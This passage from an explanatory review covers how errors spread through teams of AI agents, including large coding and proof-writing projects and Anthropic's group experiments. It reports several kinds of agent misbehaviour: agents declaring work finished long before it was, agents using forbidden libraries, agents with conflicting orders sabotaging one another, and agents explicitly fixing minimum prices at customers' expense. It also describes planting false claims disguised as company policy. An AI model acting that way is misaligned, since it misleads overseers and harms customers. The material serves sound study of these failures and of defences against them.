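The researchers tried telling every agent to challenge the work it received and adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester, rewriting the coder's instructions had cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. With both remedies, the score rose to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss.

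### An epidemic model of a false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim like an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if it asserts it or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it does not count. The model tracks *s*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + [1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)] × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

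The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim. The agent drops the claim with probability δ, for example because it checks a source, and otherwise keeps it. The second term covers an agent that does not yet hold the claim. β is the probability that one infected agent's message persuades a reader in one round. The product, taken over all the agents whose messages agent *i* reads, is the probability that none of them persuades it, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one does. If β is 0.37 and an agent reads messages from two infected agents, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.63², or about 60%.

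To estimate β and δ, the researchers gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each topology.

| Topology | β (spread per link) | δ (recovery) | Final share of agents with the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
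| Decentralized | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The codeword spread quickly through the centralized team and more slowly through the decentralized one, but it reached nearly every agent in both. β describes a single link, not the whole team. A worker in the centralized team reads only the hub, while an agent in the decentralized team reads four others, so it has four chances to pick up the codeword. The chain has the highest β, but the codeword must pass through every other agent before it reaches the last one.

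Running the equation forward with the fitted values shows how much the starting point matters.

| Where the codeword starts | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a centralized team | 74% | 91% | 97% |
| Worker in a centralized team | 33% | 65% | 86% |
| Any agent in a decentralized team | 49% | 78% | 92% |

A centralized team is therefore the fastest to spread the hub's errors and the slowest to spread a worker's.

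Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign that a claim will spread. A claim held by few agents tends to grow if βρ > δ, where ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links, measures how strongly messages feed back through the team. Its value is 2 for the five-agent centralized team, 4 for the decentralized one, and 0 for a one-way chain, where no message returns to an earlier agent. By this rule, a claim in a chain should die out, but the codeword reached 92% of the chain. In the model, the claim does die out eventually, but at a recovery rate of 0.005 that takes hundreds of rounds, and the team finishes its work after five. The researchers describe the rule as a heuristic, and it is not useful for chains.

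A codeword also makes no claim that an agent could doubt. The fitted values therefore measure how readily agents copy something harmless, which may differ from how readily they believe something false.

### From codewords to false claims

The researchers next used a claim with some content, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the standing instructions of the first agent in teams of three or four agents, built with six popular frameworks. With five of the frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and with the sixth, 89% did on average. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not stop the notice from spreading. However, agents normally treat standing instructions as authoritative, so this placement made the notice unusually credible.

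Xie and colleagues compared claims that started with the hub and claims that started with a worker in the two centralized frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. A claim from the hub infected the whole team in both frameworks. The infection rate for a claim from a worker was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

These figures for workers are far below what the epidemic model gives with the codeword values. The most likely reason is that workers follow what the hub tells them, but the hub does not have to repeat what workers report. The model cannot represent this difference in influence because it uses the same β for every link.

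The wording of a claim mattered too. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim into ordinary messages, it reached the final product in less than 12% of tasks in every setting except a set of logic and calculation problems in MetaGPT, where the figure was 47%. When they presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it succeeded in 85% to 100% of tasks in five of the frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. This suggests that one wrong message does not usually spread through a team unless it comes from a trusted source or appears to.

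The paper also argues that errors become harder to correct with time, but its evidence for this is weaker. A team had accumulated 1.0 round of polluted work when somebody intervened at step 2, and 3.9 rounds by step 6. More polluted work will always have built up by the time of a later intervention, so these figures measure how much there is to redo, not whether the agents resist correction.

### Checking claims before they travel

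The proposed remedy is a program that sits between the agents and reads every message before delivery. It works as follows:

1. It splits the message into separate claims. "The data has moved to the new server and contains 4,000 rows" becomes two.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass, and claims that contradict it do not.
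3. Anything else counts as uncertain. Depending on the setting, the program labels all uncertain claims and lets them through, checks only those from influential agents, or checks every one against outside evidence.
4. If any claim fails, the program returns the whole message to its sender with the reasons and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts, it deletes the claims that still fail and sends the rest.

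Xie and colleagues tested the new program on one framework for each of three topologies, with both plain and disguised false claims. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, 32% of final products were free of the planted claim. With the program, 89% were free of it in the setting that used the fewest tokens, and 94% in the strictest. The first setting used about 1.7 times as many tokens per good result as self-review, and the strictest about 4.5 times as many.

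Two alternatives to the claim checker kept the planted claim out of 76% and 79% of products, but largely by halting the work. Only 16% and 11% of their runs produced a usable product without the planted claim, compared with 88% to 93% for the claim checker.

The program performed worse than its averages in some cases. In LangGraph, the setting that used the fewest tokens kept out only 58% of claims that posed as company policy. Detection alone also helped little. When the program could detect problems but not block or return messages, only 3% of products were clean, compared with 2% with no defense, and this version used nearly five times as many tokens.

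The program checked uncertain claims with a small language model and a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A team doing original work may have no such knowledge base. The program is also a kind of hub, since every message passes through it. If it confirmed a false claim, it would then block the agents that contradicted that claim.

### Predicting the spread from each agent's responses

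The epidemic model gives every agent the same susceptibility. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure it separately for each agent with a method they call REPA. They run a team twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model then scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed between the runs, on four kinds of error, including false facts and invented content.

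Suppose a planted error changes an agent's input by 0.8 and its output by 0.4. The agent has halved the disturbance. If the next agent turns an input change of 0.4 into an output change of 0.5, it has amplified it. An agent that ignores the error altogether has a response near zero. After many such pairs of runs, REPA has an estimate of how each agent combines its inputs and how it responds to them. It can then predict the change in the team's final answer:

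*y* = *C* (*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ) *MBz*

Here *z* is the planted change, *B* describes which agents receive it, and *M* contains each agent's response. *W* carries a change across one link and through the next agent, so *W*² covers routes of two links. *L* is the length of the longest route, and *C* picks out the final answer. The formula adds up the error's effects along every route to the final answer.

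The researchers tested REPA on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, using three Qwen models in six kinds of team. REPA predicted how the test conditions would rank by how strongly the final answer changed, and its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual one (1 would be a perfect match). A direct regression from the planted change to the final one averaged 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of a change, with an average error of about 0.23 compared with 0.25.

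The comparison somewhat favors REPA. Yu and colleagues fitted the direct regression to errors planted in different places without including each error's location as an input, whereas REPA uses that information. Some of REPA's advantage may come from using the error's starting point rather than from measuring each agent.

REPA predicts how much an answer changes, so these correlations don't measure the team's chance of failing either. An answer can change because an agent noticed the planted error and wrote about it. Yu and colleagues say their scores are not failure probabilities.

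Yu and colleagues measured failures separately, and their results are much less alarming than those from *From Spark to Fire*. When a single agent received the planted error, the teams' accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When the error was in material that all the agents shared, it fell by 16 to 27 points. However, Xie and colleagues counted agents that relied on the planted claim, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers. A planted error cannot lower accuracy on a question that the team would have got wrong anyway, and some of Yu and colleagues' teams were right less than 40% of the time even without one.

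The larger loss from shared material is expected if the agents' errors are correlated. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs several copies of its last agent. The copies cannot mask an error that they all receive from the same earlier stage.

REPA may be more useful for finding faults than for forecasting them. In one test, the researchers disabled some agents' functions, which cut accuracy from about 32% to 17%. They then restored one agent's original instructions in each team. When they used REPA to choose that agent, accuracy returned to 31%. Choosing the agent whose behavior had changed most worked less well, because an agent's behavior can change a lot in response to a fault upstream.

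Errors can also diminish as agents pass them on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tested chains of up to three agents, with no planned attack. Each agent refined the previous agent's answer. The average score for factual inconsistencies fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. However, each handoff also slightly reduced factual consistency and overall quality, so it is unclear whether the final answers were more accurate. Still, errors may spread differently when agents revise the answers they receive than when they build on them.

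### Failures that nobody planted

Planted errors show how a team handles a mistake, but not which mistakes teams make on their own. To find those, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read records of ordinary runs in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They identified 14 types of failure from 150 records and sorted them into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Human annotators agreed closely on how to classify the failures (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The full collection has more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. A catalogue like this can show that a run contained a certain mistake, but it can't show that the run would have succeeded without it.

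*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) later applied the catalogue to new cases. In one, a pipeline committed to a confident probability because its later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, the checking itself caused the failure, as agents criticized one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared.

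*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the catalogue of failures to agents that work for different people and keep information private. Some of the original failures, such as losing the conversation history, cannot occur in the same form because these agents share no process. Other failures arise only because the agents work for different people. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) returns to planted faults, now placed in the communication between agents, and compares matched runs to find failures that produce no visible warning.

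### The hub as checkpoint and as broadcaster

The results about hubs are consistent, because a hub both collects work from the other agents and sends them instructions. Huang and colleagues planted errors in work that a sound judge or critic would examine, and these teams lost little performance. Xie and colleagues planted a claim in the hub itself, and it reached every agent. Both effects appear in one framework, LangGraph, where the infection rate was 9.7% when the error started in a worker and 100% when it started in the hub. A hub may stop a worker's error by recognizing it or simply by not repeating it.

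*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much a team amplifies its workers' errors, with and without a hub that checks their work. Suppose *n* workers do separate parts of a job, each makes an error with probability *p*, and a single surviving error ruins the whole job. Banu defines amplification as the probability that the job fails divided by *p*. Without a check, amplification is at most *n*. If a hub catches a share *d* of the errors, amplification is at most *n*(1 − *d*), because each worker makes an error that survives with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and the chance that at least one error survives cannot exceed the sum of those *n* probabilities.

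If the workers err independently, the exact chance of failure is

1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *d*)]ⁿ.

If five workers each err 10% of the time, 41% of jobs contain an error. A hub that catches 80% of errors cuts this to about 10%. Banu's formula leaves out the hub's own mistakes, but they are easy to add. If the hub's plan is wrong 5% of the time, and a wrong plan always ruins the job, the total failure rate rises to about 14%.

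| What the hub does | Chance that the plan is wrong | Jobs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No hub | – | 41% |
| Catches 80% of workers' errors | 0% | 10% |
| Catches 80% of workers' errors | 5% | 14% |
| Catches 95% of workers' errors | 5% | 7% |
| Relays work without checking it | 5% | 44% |

A hub that only relays messages makes the team slightly worse than having no hub, because it adds a way to fail without removing any. If the hub catches 80% of workers' errors, the team would do better without it only if the hub's plan were wrong more than a third of the time. But checking workers can't bring the failure rate below 5%, because the plan itself is wrong that often.

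Banu's assumption that workers err independently is needed for the exact formula but not for the upper limits. Correlated errors mainly affect *d*. Suppose all five workers make the same mistake on the same 10% of jobs. Without a hub, only 10% of jobs fail, but a hub that finds errors by comparing the workers' answers will catch none of these mistakes because all five answers agree.

Detection also depends on the kind of mistake, as with the misleading code comments. The limit still holds if *d* is an average, but an average measured on obvious errors will be too high for subtle ones. The assumption that one surviving error ruins the job is reasonable for a program whose parts must all work, but not for a debate, where a judge needs only one good answer.

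More seriously, the calculation assumes that the hub never damages correct work. If the hub also changed 5% of correct parts into wrong ones, the five-worker team with a perfect plan would fail 29% of the time instead of 10%. Such damage can happen, as it did when the forecasting agents argued a correct minority out of its view.

Banu compares the theory with Kim and colleagues' amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4, but warns that these figures measure something different. Huang's experiment is more direct evidence that checking helps.

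A team can also check the plan. If another agent caught 80% of bad plans before the work began, failures in the five-worker example would fall from 14% to 10.5%, nearly the rate with a perfect plan. The workers may be poor at catching bad plans. Huang and colleagues observed that Camel's assistant struggled to recognize bad instructions because its role was to follow them. Telling agents to challenge what they receive helped when a coder was faulty, but the researchers did not test it against a faulty planner.

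## Large coding and proof-writing teams: from equal agents to lead agents

The experiments so far used small teams on short tasks. In 2026, two companies ran much larger teams for days at a time. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, used hundreds of agents to write a web browser. Anthropic used dozens of agents, and later a thousand, to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. Both companies eventually put some agents in charge of others. This seems to have helped at Cursor, but at Anthropic the lead agent's contribution is hard to separate from those of a shared database and an automatic proof checker.

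### Equal agents and a shared file

Wilson Lin, the engineer behind Cursor's browser, describes the project's successive designs in *Towards self-driving codebases*. He began with one agent, which lost track of its work and often declared success long before it had finished. He later tried a team of equal agents, which coordinated through a shared file listing what each was doing. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two would claim the same task.

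Agents often held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents together worked only as fast as one to three would. Suppose an agent holds the lock for five minutes to claim a task, then works on the task for ten. Alone, it finishes four tasks an hour. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so a team of any size can claim at most 12 tasks an hour, the pace of three agents.

Lin then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, and an update failed only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but according to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin's first report on the project, the agents still made small, safe changes instead of taking responsibility for hard problems. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy.

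Equal agents sometimes avoid this failure. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler can build the Linux kernel. According to an outline in course slides from UT Austin, each agent claimed a task by adding a file to the shared code, and had to try again if its claim conflicted with another agent's. The outline includes no lead agent that assigns tasks. However, Carlini's team was smaller than Cursor's later ones, and a compiler is easier to test than a browser because one can check whether the programs it builds run correctly.

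### From one planner to a tree of planners

Cursor's next design had four roles. A planner wrote a complete plan, an executor took charge of carrying it out, workers did the tasks the executor assigned, and a judge decided whether the team needed another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted as long as its slowest worker. If each of 100 workers has a 1 in 50 chance of getting stuck, at least one gets stuck in 87% of rounds. The team also could not easily change its plan mid-round.

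Lin therefore merged the planner and the executor into one agent that ran continuously, and removed the judge. This new executor paused at random, stopped handing out tasks, wrote code itself and declared the project finished before it was. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs, since it had to plan, do research, assign tasks, review code, merge the results and decide when to stop.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task and works on its own copy of the program. It communicates with no other agent until it finishes, when it sends a single report, including any concerns or unexpected findings, to the planner that requested the work. Information therefore travels both up and down the tree, but no planner has to follow everything.

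In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview by a software developer, Lin says the project peaked at about 2,000 agents. Lin split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own instructions and its own machine running about 300 agents, so the agents did not form a single hierarchy. A screenshot of one stream's team shows nine planners and 111 tasks in progress, or about 12 per planner.

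*Numina Fuse* (2026) describes a similar change in another group's system for writing computer-checked proofs. The system began as one agent, then became a fixed sequence of writer, reviewer and prover agents with a human as the final check, and ended as an orchestrator that gives work to specialists and to other orchestrators. Its developers let agents take over more of the work as models improved, so better models may partly explain the change in design.

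The same is true of Cursor, where Lin switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2 during the project. He considers the prompts more important than the models or the software around them. He tried the designs one after another, without a controlled comparison, so his account is good evidence that these designs failed in the ways he describes but weaker evidence that hierarchy fixed the problems. With newer models and better prompts, a team of equal agents might do much better.

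### Why Cursor removed its integrator

Cursor's team originally had an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all work and resolved conflicts before adding it to the shared program. With hundreds of workers, the integrator quickly became a bottleneck. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour, and an integrator that spent a minute on each would pass only 60. Lin removed the integrator and let workers resolve their own conflicts. He told Willison that most commits did not conflict, because the planners gave workers tasks that rarely overlapped.

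Lin also stopped requiring the program to be free of errors before every commit. Under the old rule, a single typo could hold up the whole team. Many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in one another's way. Once Lin dropped the rule, agents could leave an error to whichever agent was responsible for that part. He reports that the error rate then stayed low and steady.

But even with a steady rate of errors, the program may almost never work. The average number of unfixed errors equals the number introduced per hour multiplied by the hours each takes to fix. If 1% of 1,000 hourly commits introduce an error and each error takes six minutes to fix, there is one unfixed error on average. If errors arise independently, the program is then free of errors about 37% of the time. If 5% of commits introduce an error, the average rises to five, and the program is free of errors less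 than 1% of the time.

Two days after Cursor announced the browser, an outside developer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. At the peak rate, agents made 100 commits in only six minutes, so these failures don't show that errors were piling up. Cursor had, however, announced the browser without pointing to a version that worked. It soon added build instructions, and Willison got the browser running. In a demonstration for him, the browser displayed Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly and with JavaScript turned off.

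Lin's remedy is a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the program and fixes the remaining errors before release. Workers therefore don't have to wait for a check, and users still get only checked versions.

Researchers at Meta took the opposite approach and checked every change before it joined the main version. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes 30,000 agents that spent a week turning a mathematics textbook into 130,000 lines of computer-checkable proof. Two reviewers had to approve each change, and the whole project had to compile. The main version therefore always worked, but changes had to wait in a single queue, which slowed the project. By the time a change reached the front, it often no longer fitted the main version, and its author had to revise it and queue again.

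Gloeckle and colleagues suggest testing changes in batches and, when a batch fails, splitting it to find the faulty change. A gate that takes a minute per test could handle about 1,000 changes an hour in batches of 17. If 2% of changes are faulty, about 71% of those batches would pass the first time.

A checkpoint needs to be stricter when more work can build on an error before somebody finds it. A typo in a browser's code shows up the next time an agent compiles it, but a wrong decision about how the browser's parts fit together can affect months of later work, and compiling may never reveal it.

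### Bad instructions from the top

Cursor's hierarchy did little to correct poor instructions from Lin. When he told the agents to implement the official web specifications without saying which parts mattered most, they spent time on features that few websites use. He wanted them to write the browser from scratch but did not list the forbidden libraries, so they used existing code for parts they should have written. The first version's architecture also could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial specification.

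Lin could stop a run but not redirect it, so a bad instruction could affect up to a week of work by hundreds of agents. Workers knew only their own tasks, so they could not easily see that the overall plan was wrong. Their reports could warn a planner, but the planners were following the same instructions. Explicit rules about libraries corrected that mistake in a later run, which suggests that the instructions were at fault, not the agents' ability. As in Xie and colleagues' experiments, an error from a trusted source at the top spread easily.

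### Eleven days with a shared graph

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means writing out every step in a language like Lean so that a computer can check it.

Anthropic's first attempts to have a team of Claude agents do this failed. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, adds that they duplicated one another's work. The team succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of mathematical statements. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain how it works:

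1. An agent posts a statement that needs a proof, such as theorem A.
2. Another agent proves that A follows from two simpler statements, B and C, and posts those as open problems.
3. Other agents search the graph for open problems and prove B and C separately.
4. Once B and C both have proofs, the platform marks A as proved.

This removes the need for an integrator. An agent working on B needs only the statement of B, so the platform can check each proof separately. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so a later change cannot undermine work that relies on it. Cursor's workers had less protection, because a change to one part of the browser could break another.

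The successful run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026, and Anthropic published the result in September. Dozens of agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's later account describes a researcher as directing the work, but he did so lightly, occasionally telling the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing a theorem by Barry Mazur soon. Apart from the one-line statement of the goal, humans wrote none of the mathematics or the Lean code.

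The agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account, reports that this caught several false statements early, but reviewers also made mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) because it had reasoned through a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone built on the lemma.

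The shared graph did not prevent all duplication. By Claude's count, roughly 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This is partly because the agents worked in isolation, and an agent that cannot easily use another's small lemma has to prove it again.

Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me formalized a textbook in 151,000 lines, slightly more than Meta's 30,000 agents wrote for a different book. Chen's agents also ran on newer models, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the platform's effect from that of better models.

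### One lead and 999 helpers

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes a second formalization, done without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. Martin and colleagues made one agent the lead and 999 others its helpers. They told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

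The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. It wrote a third as many tokens, and its proof was one-seventh as long. However, Martin and colleagues gave it a head start: 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The lead therefore did not have to work out the overall approach or choose the main stages, which is much of what a planner would normally do.

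The lead also cannot have supervised each helper closely, because giving every helper a new task once an hour would have required an assignment every 3.6 seconds. It could have posted many tasks to the database at once, but the helpers would then have had to divide the work among themselves by claiming tasks there. More plausibly, the lead set the broad division of work and the helpers coordinated much of the rest through the database. About every 90 minutes, the lead also received an automatic message with the time remaining and encouragement to keep going.

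The team of a thousand agents produced about 70 million tokens an hour, compared with about 23 million for the first team. It had at least ten times as many agents but only about three times the output. Some helpers may have been idle, reading others' work, or waiting for Lean to check a proof.

Comparing the two runs does not show how much the lead contributed, because the model, team size, starting material and coordination method also changed. A job title alone may matter little, since naming one agent CEO made little difference when teams of Claude agents built games.

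The case for shared records is somewhat stronger, because the same project failed without the Prove2Me graph and succeeded with it. But Anthropic also changed the software that ran the agents when it adopted the platform, so this was not a clean test either.

Cursor's equal agents also had a shared record, but it did not prevent their problems. Their file listed who was working on what, whereas the Prove2Me graph also showed how the tasks depended on one another and which were ready to start. The November database could handle updates from a thousand agents at once, while Cursor's original file allowed only one at a time. The proof-writing agents' tasks also had a clear end, because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it.

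A shared record can also be combined with a brief period of leadership. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao and Mirhoseini, 2026), two agents exchange findings through a common board, with no permanent orchestrator. The first agent to start reserves part of the work for itself and posts tasks for the other. After that, both can post and claim tasks. If the first agent stops before dividing the work, the second takes over.

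### What the proof checker could catch

Agents on Prove2Me could post a false lemma, and others could build on it, but none could get it accepted as proved. Any theorem that relied on it would remain unproved until someone replaced the lemma, so a false lemma could waste work but could not enter the finished proof. On the ninth day of the first run, agents found that a statement was false as written. They corrected it, and less than three hours later they had proved the whole branch that depended on it.

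Without automatic checking, even very careful reviewers would struggle with a proof of this size. The first proof used 29,511 theorems. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all of them were sound would be about 5%.

Checking each theorem separately does not catch circular reasoning. If one agent proves A by assuming B, and another proves B by assuming A, each proof is valid on its own but neither theorem has been established. Anthropic therefore recompiled all the theorems outside the platform as a single project, which would have failed if any theorem had depended on itself. A second, independently written checker also accepted the proof.

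Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a very short "proof" of the theorem appear valid. Two ways of running the same calculation gave different answers, and that contradiction could be used to prove any statement. However, the trick added an axiom, or unproved assumption, to the proof's list of axioms. Anthropic's build would have rejected this "proof" because it accepted only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

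Lean also cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended, as *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) points out. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), an agent translated a rule of logic from a textbook but left out two conditions. Lean accepted the translated rule, even though the rule allowed invalid conclusions. Human experts spent a combined total of about six months reviewing that project and rewrote roughly 30% of its major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

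This problem hardly affects the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The final statement is short enough for people to check, and a separate program confirmed that it matched a reference version. An odd definition in the middle of the proof cannot weaken the result, because the theorem still follows from the standard axioms. But readers of a textbook may want to use any of its definitions, so each has to be right.

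Most work that companies might give to a thousand agents has no equivalent of Lean. The compiler in Cursor's project could catch typos and parts that did not fit together, but not an architecture that would prevent the browser from growing. If the lead in the November run had divided the theorem into the wrong parts, the team would have found out, because the agents would have been unable to assemble them into a proof that Lean accepted. A lead that divided up a market forecast or a review of medical evidence could build a false assumption into every part, and the parts would still fit together.

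## Groups of Claude agents: conformity, hidden facts and sabotage

Most groups of agents have no proof checker and must rely on one another's judgment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of Claude agents that worked this way, usually with no agent in charge. The groups did well at a search that was easy to divide. But the agents tended to make the same choices, most groups overlooked facts that only one member knew, and agents with conflicting orders sabotaged one another.

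### A search by 45 agents

Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents all had the same prompt, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. The table gives the results for one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

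| | Cooperating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Found per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Found per million tokens, core directories only | About 5 | 3.2 |

The cooperating agents found 13 times as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents, but they used four times as many tokens. They could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had instructions to focus on each project's core directories. About half of the 266 vulnerabilities were outside those directories. If only the core directories count, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability.

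That last comparison is somewhat unfair to the cooperating agents, because it includes the tokens they spent elsewhere but not what they found there. They also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of vulnerability, which may have helped. To separate the effect of cooperation from that of choosing where to look, researchers would have to give independent agents the same choice and the same number of tokens.

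Of the 21 vulnerabilities the independent agents found, the cooperating agents also found 12, so the independent agents added only nine. Anthropic nonetheless calls the methods largely complementary, because they had only 12 findings in common. The cooperating agents were still finding vulnerabilities at a steady rate, and at that rate another 6.5 million tokens would have yielded about 64 more.

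### Building a game together

Agents that write one program together depend on each other much more than agents in the vulnerability search, where an agent that missed a bug did not spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. It told some groups only to form teams and cooperate. It gave others a list of teams to form, such as programming and play-testing, or a designated CEO to assign the work.

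These differences had little effect, and every group produced a bad game with a confusing interface. This is only weak evidence that hierarchy doesn't matter, because a CEO's contribution is hard to detect when all the games are bad. The CEO's authority also came only from a prompt, whereas Cursor's system gave planners and workers different jobs and limited which agents they could communicate with.

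The agents worked together very differently depending on the model they ran on. They proposed changes as pull requests, which become part of the shared program only when somebody merges them. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both groups merged few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Agents running on newer models merged most of their changes.

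Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Anthropic measured file sharing as the average fraction of an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted by how much of each file the agent wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.18, while one that wrote 10% of each would score 0.9. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files extensively and merged most of their changes. A low score is not necessarily a failure, because keeping tasks separate can be a sensible way to divide labor.

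### Many agents making the same choice

In an early version of the game test, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave the same name to their branch, a separate line of work on the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build anything impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

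Duplicated behavior can do more harm than a duplicated name, because it can exhaust a shared resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. A single agent might gain from such persistence, but when every agent does it, they mostly get in each other's way.

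Agents also settled on the same strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. They all betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered their rewards. In a pricing game, similar behavior benefited the agents at their customers' expense. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same amount, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list.

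These examples do not show how often such coincidences happen, and Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more because they will have different histories and run on different models.

### Why copies are not independent voters

Copies of one model do not meet Condorcet's independence assumption even if they never communicate, because the same questions mislead all of them.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of questions and 10% of the time on the rest, so it is right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of five copies is right 74.6% of the time, compared with 84% for five independent voters with the same average. Adding more copies never raises the figure above 75%, because a large vote settles on the model's usual answer, which is wrong on a quarter of the questions.

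One can express this loss as an effective number of independent voters,

*n*(eff) = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

where *n* is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example, ρ is about 0.57, so 30 copies are worth only 1.7 independent voters.

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested voting among up to 30 copies of the same model, using 13 open models. Thirty copies were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent voters. On five sets of questions, going from two copies to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. The models were fairly small, and most had to answer before explaining their reasoning. Voting helped more with the two models that reasoned first, whose accuracy rose by 2.8 and 7.2 points when the number of copies went from one to 30.

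Combining models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the nine-model majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

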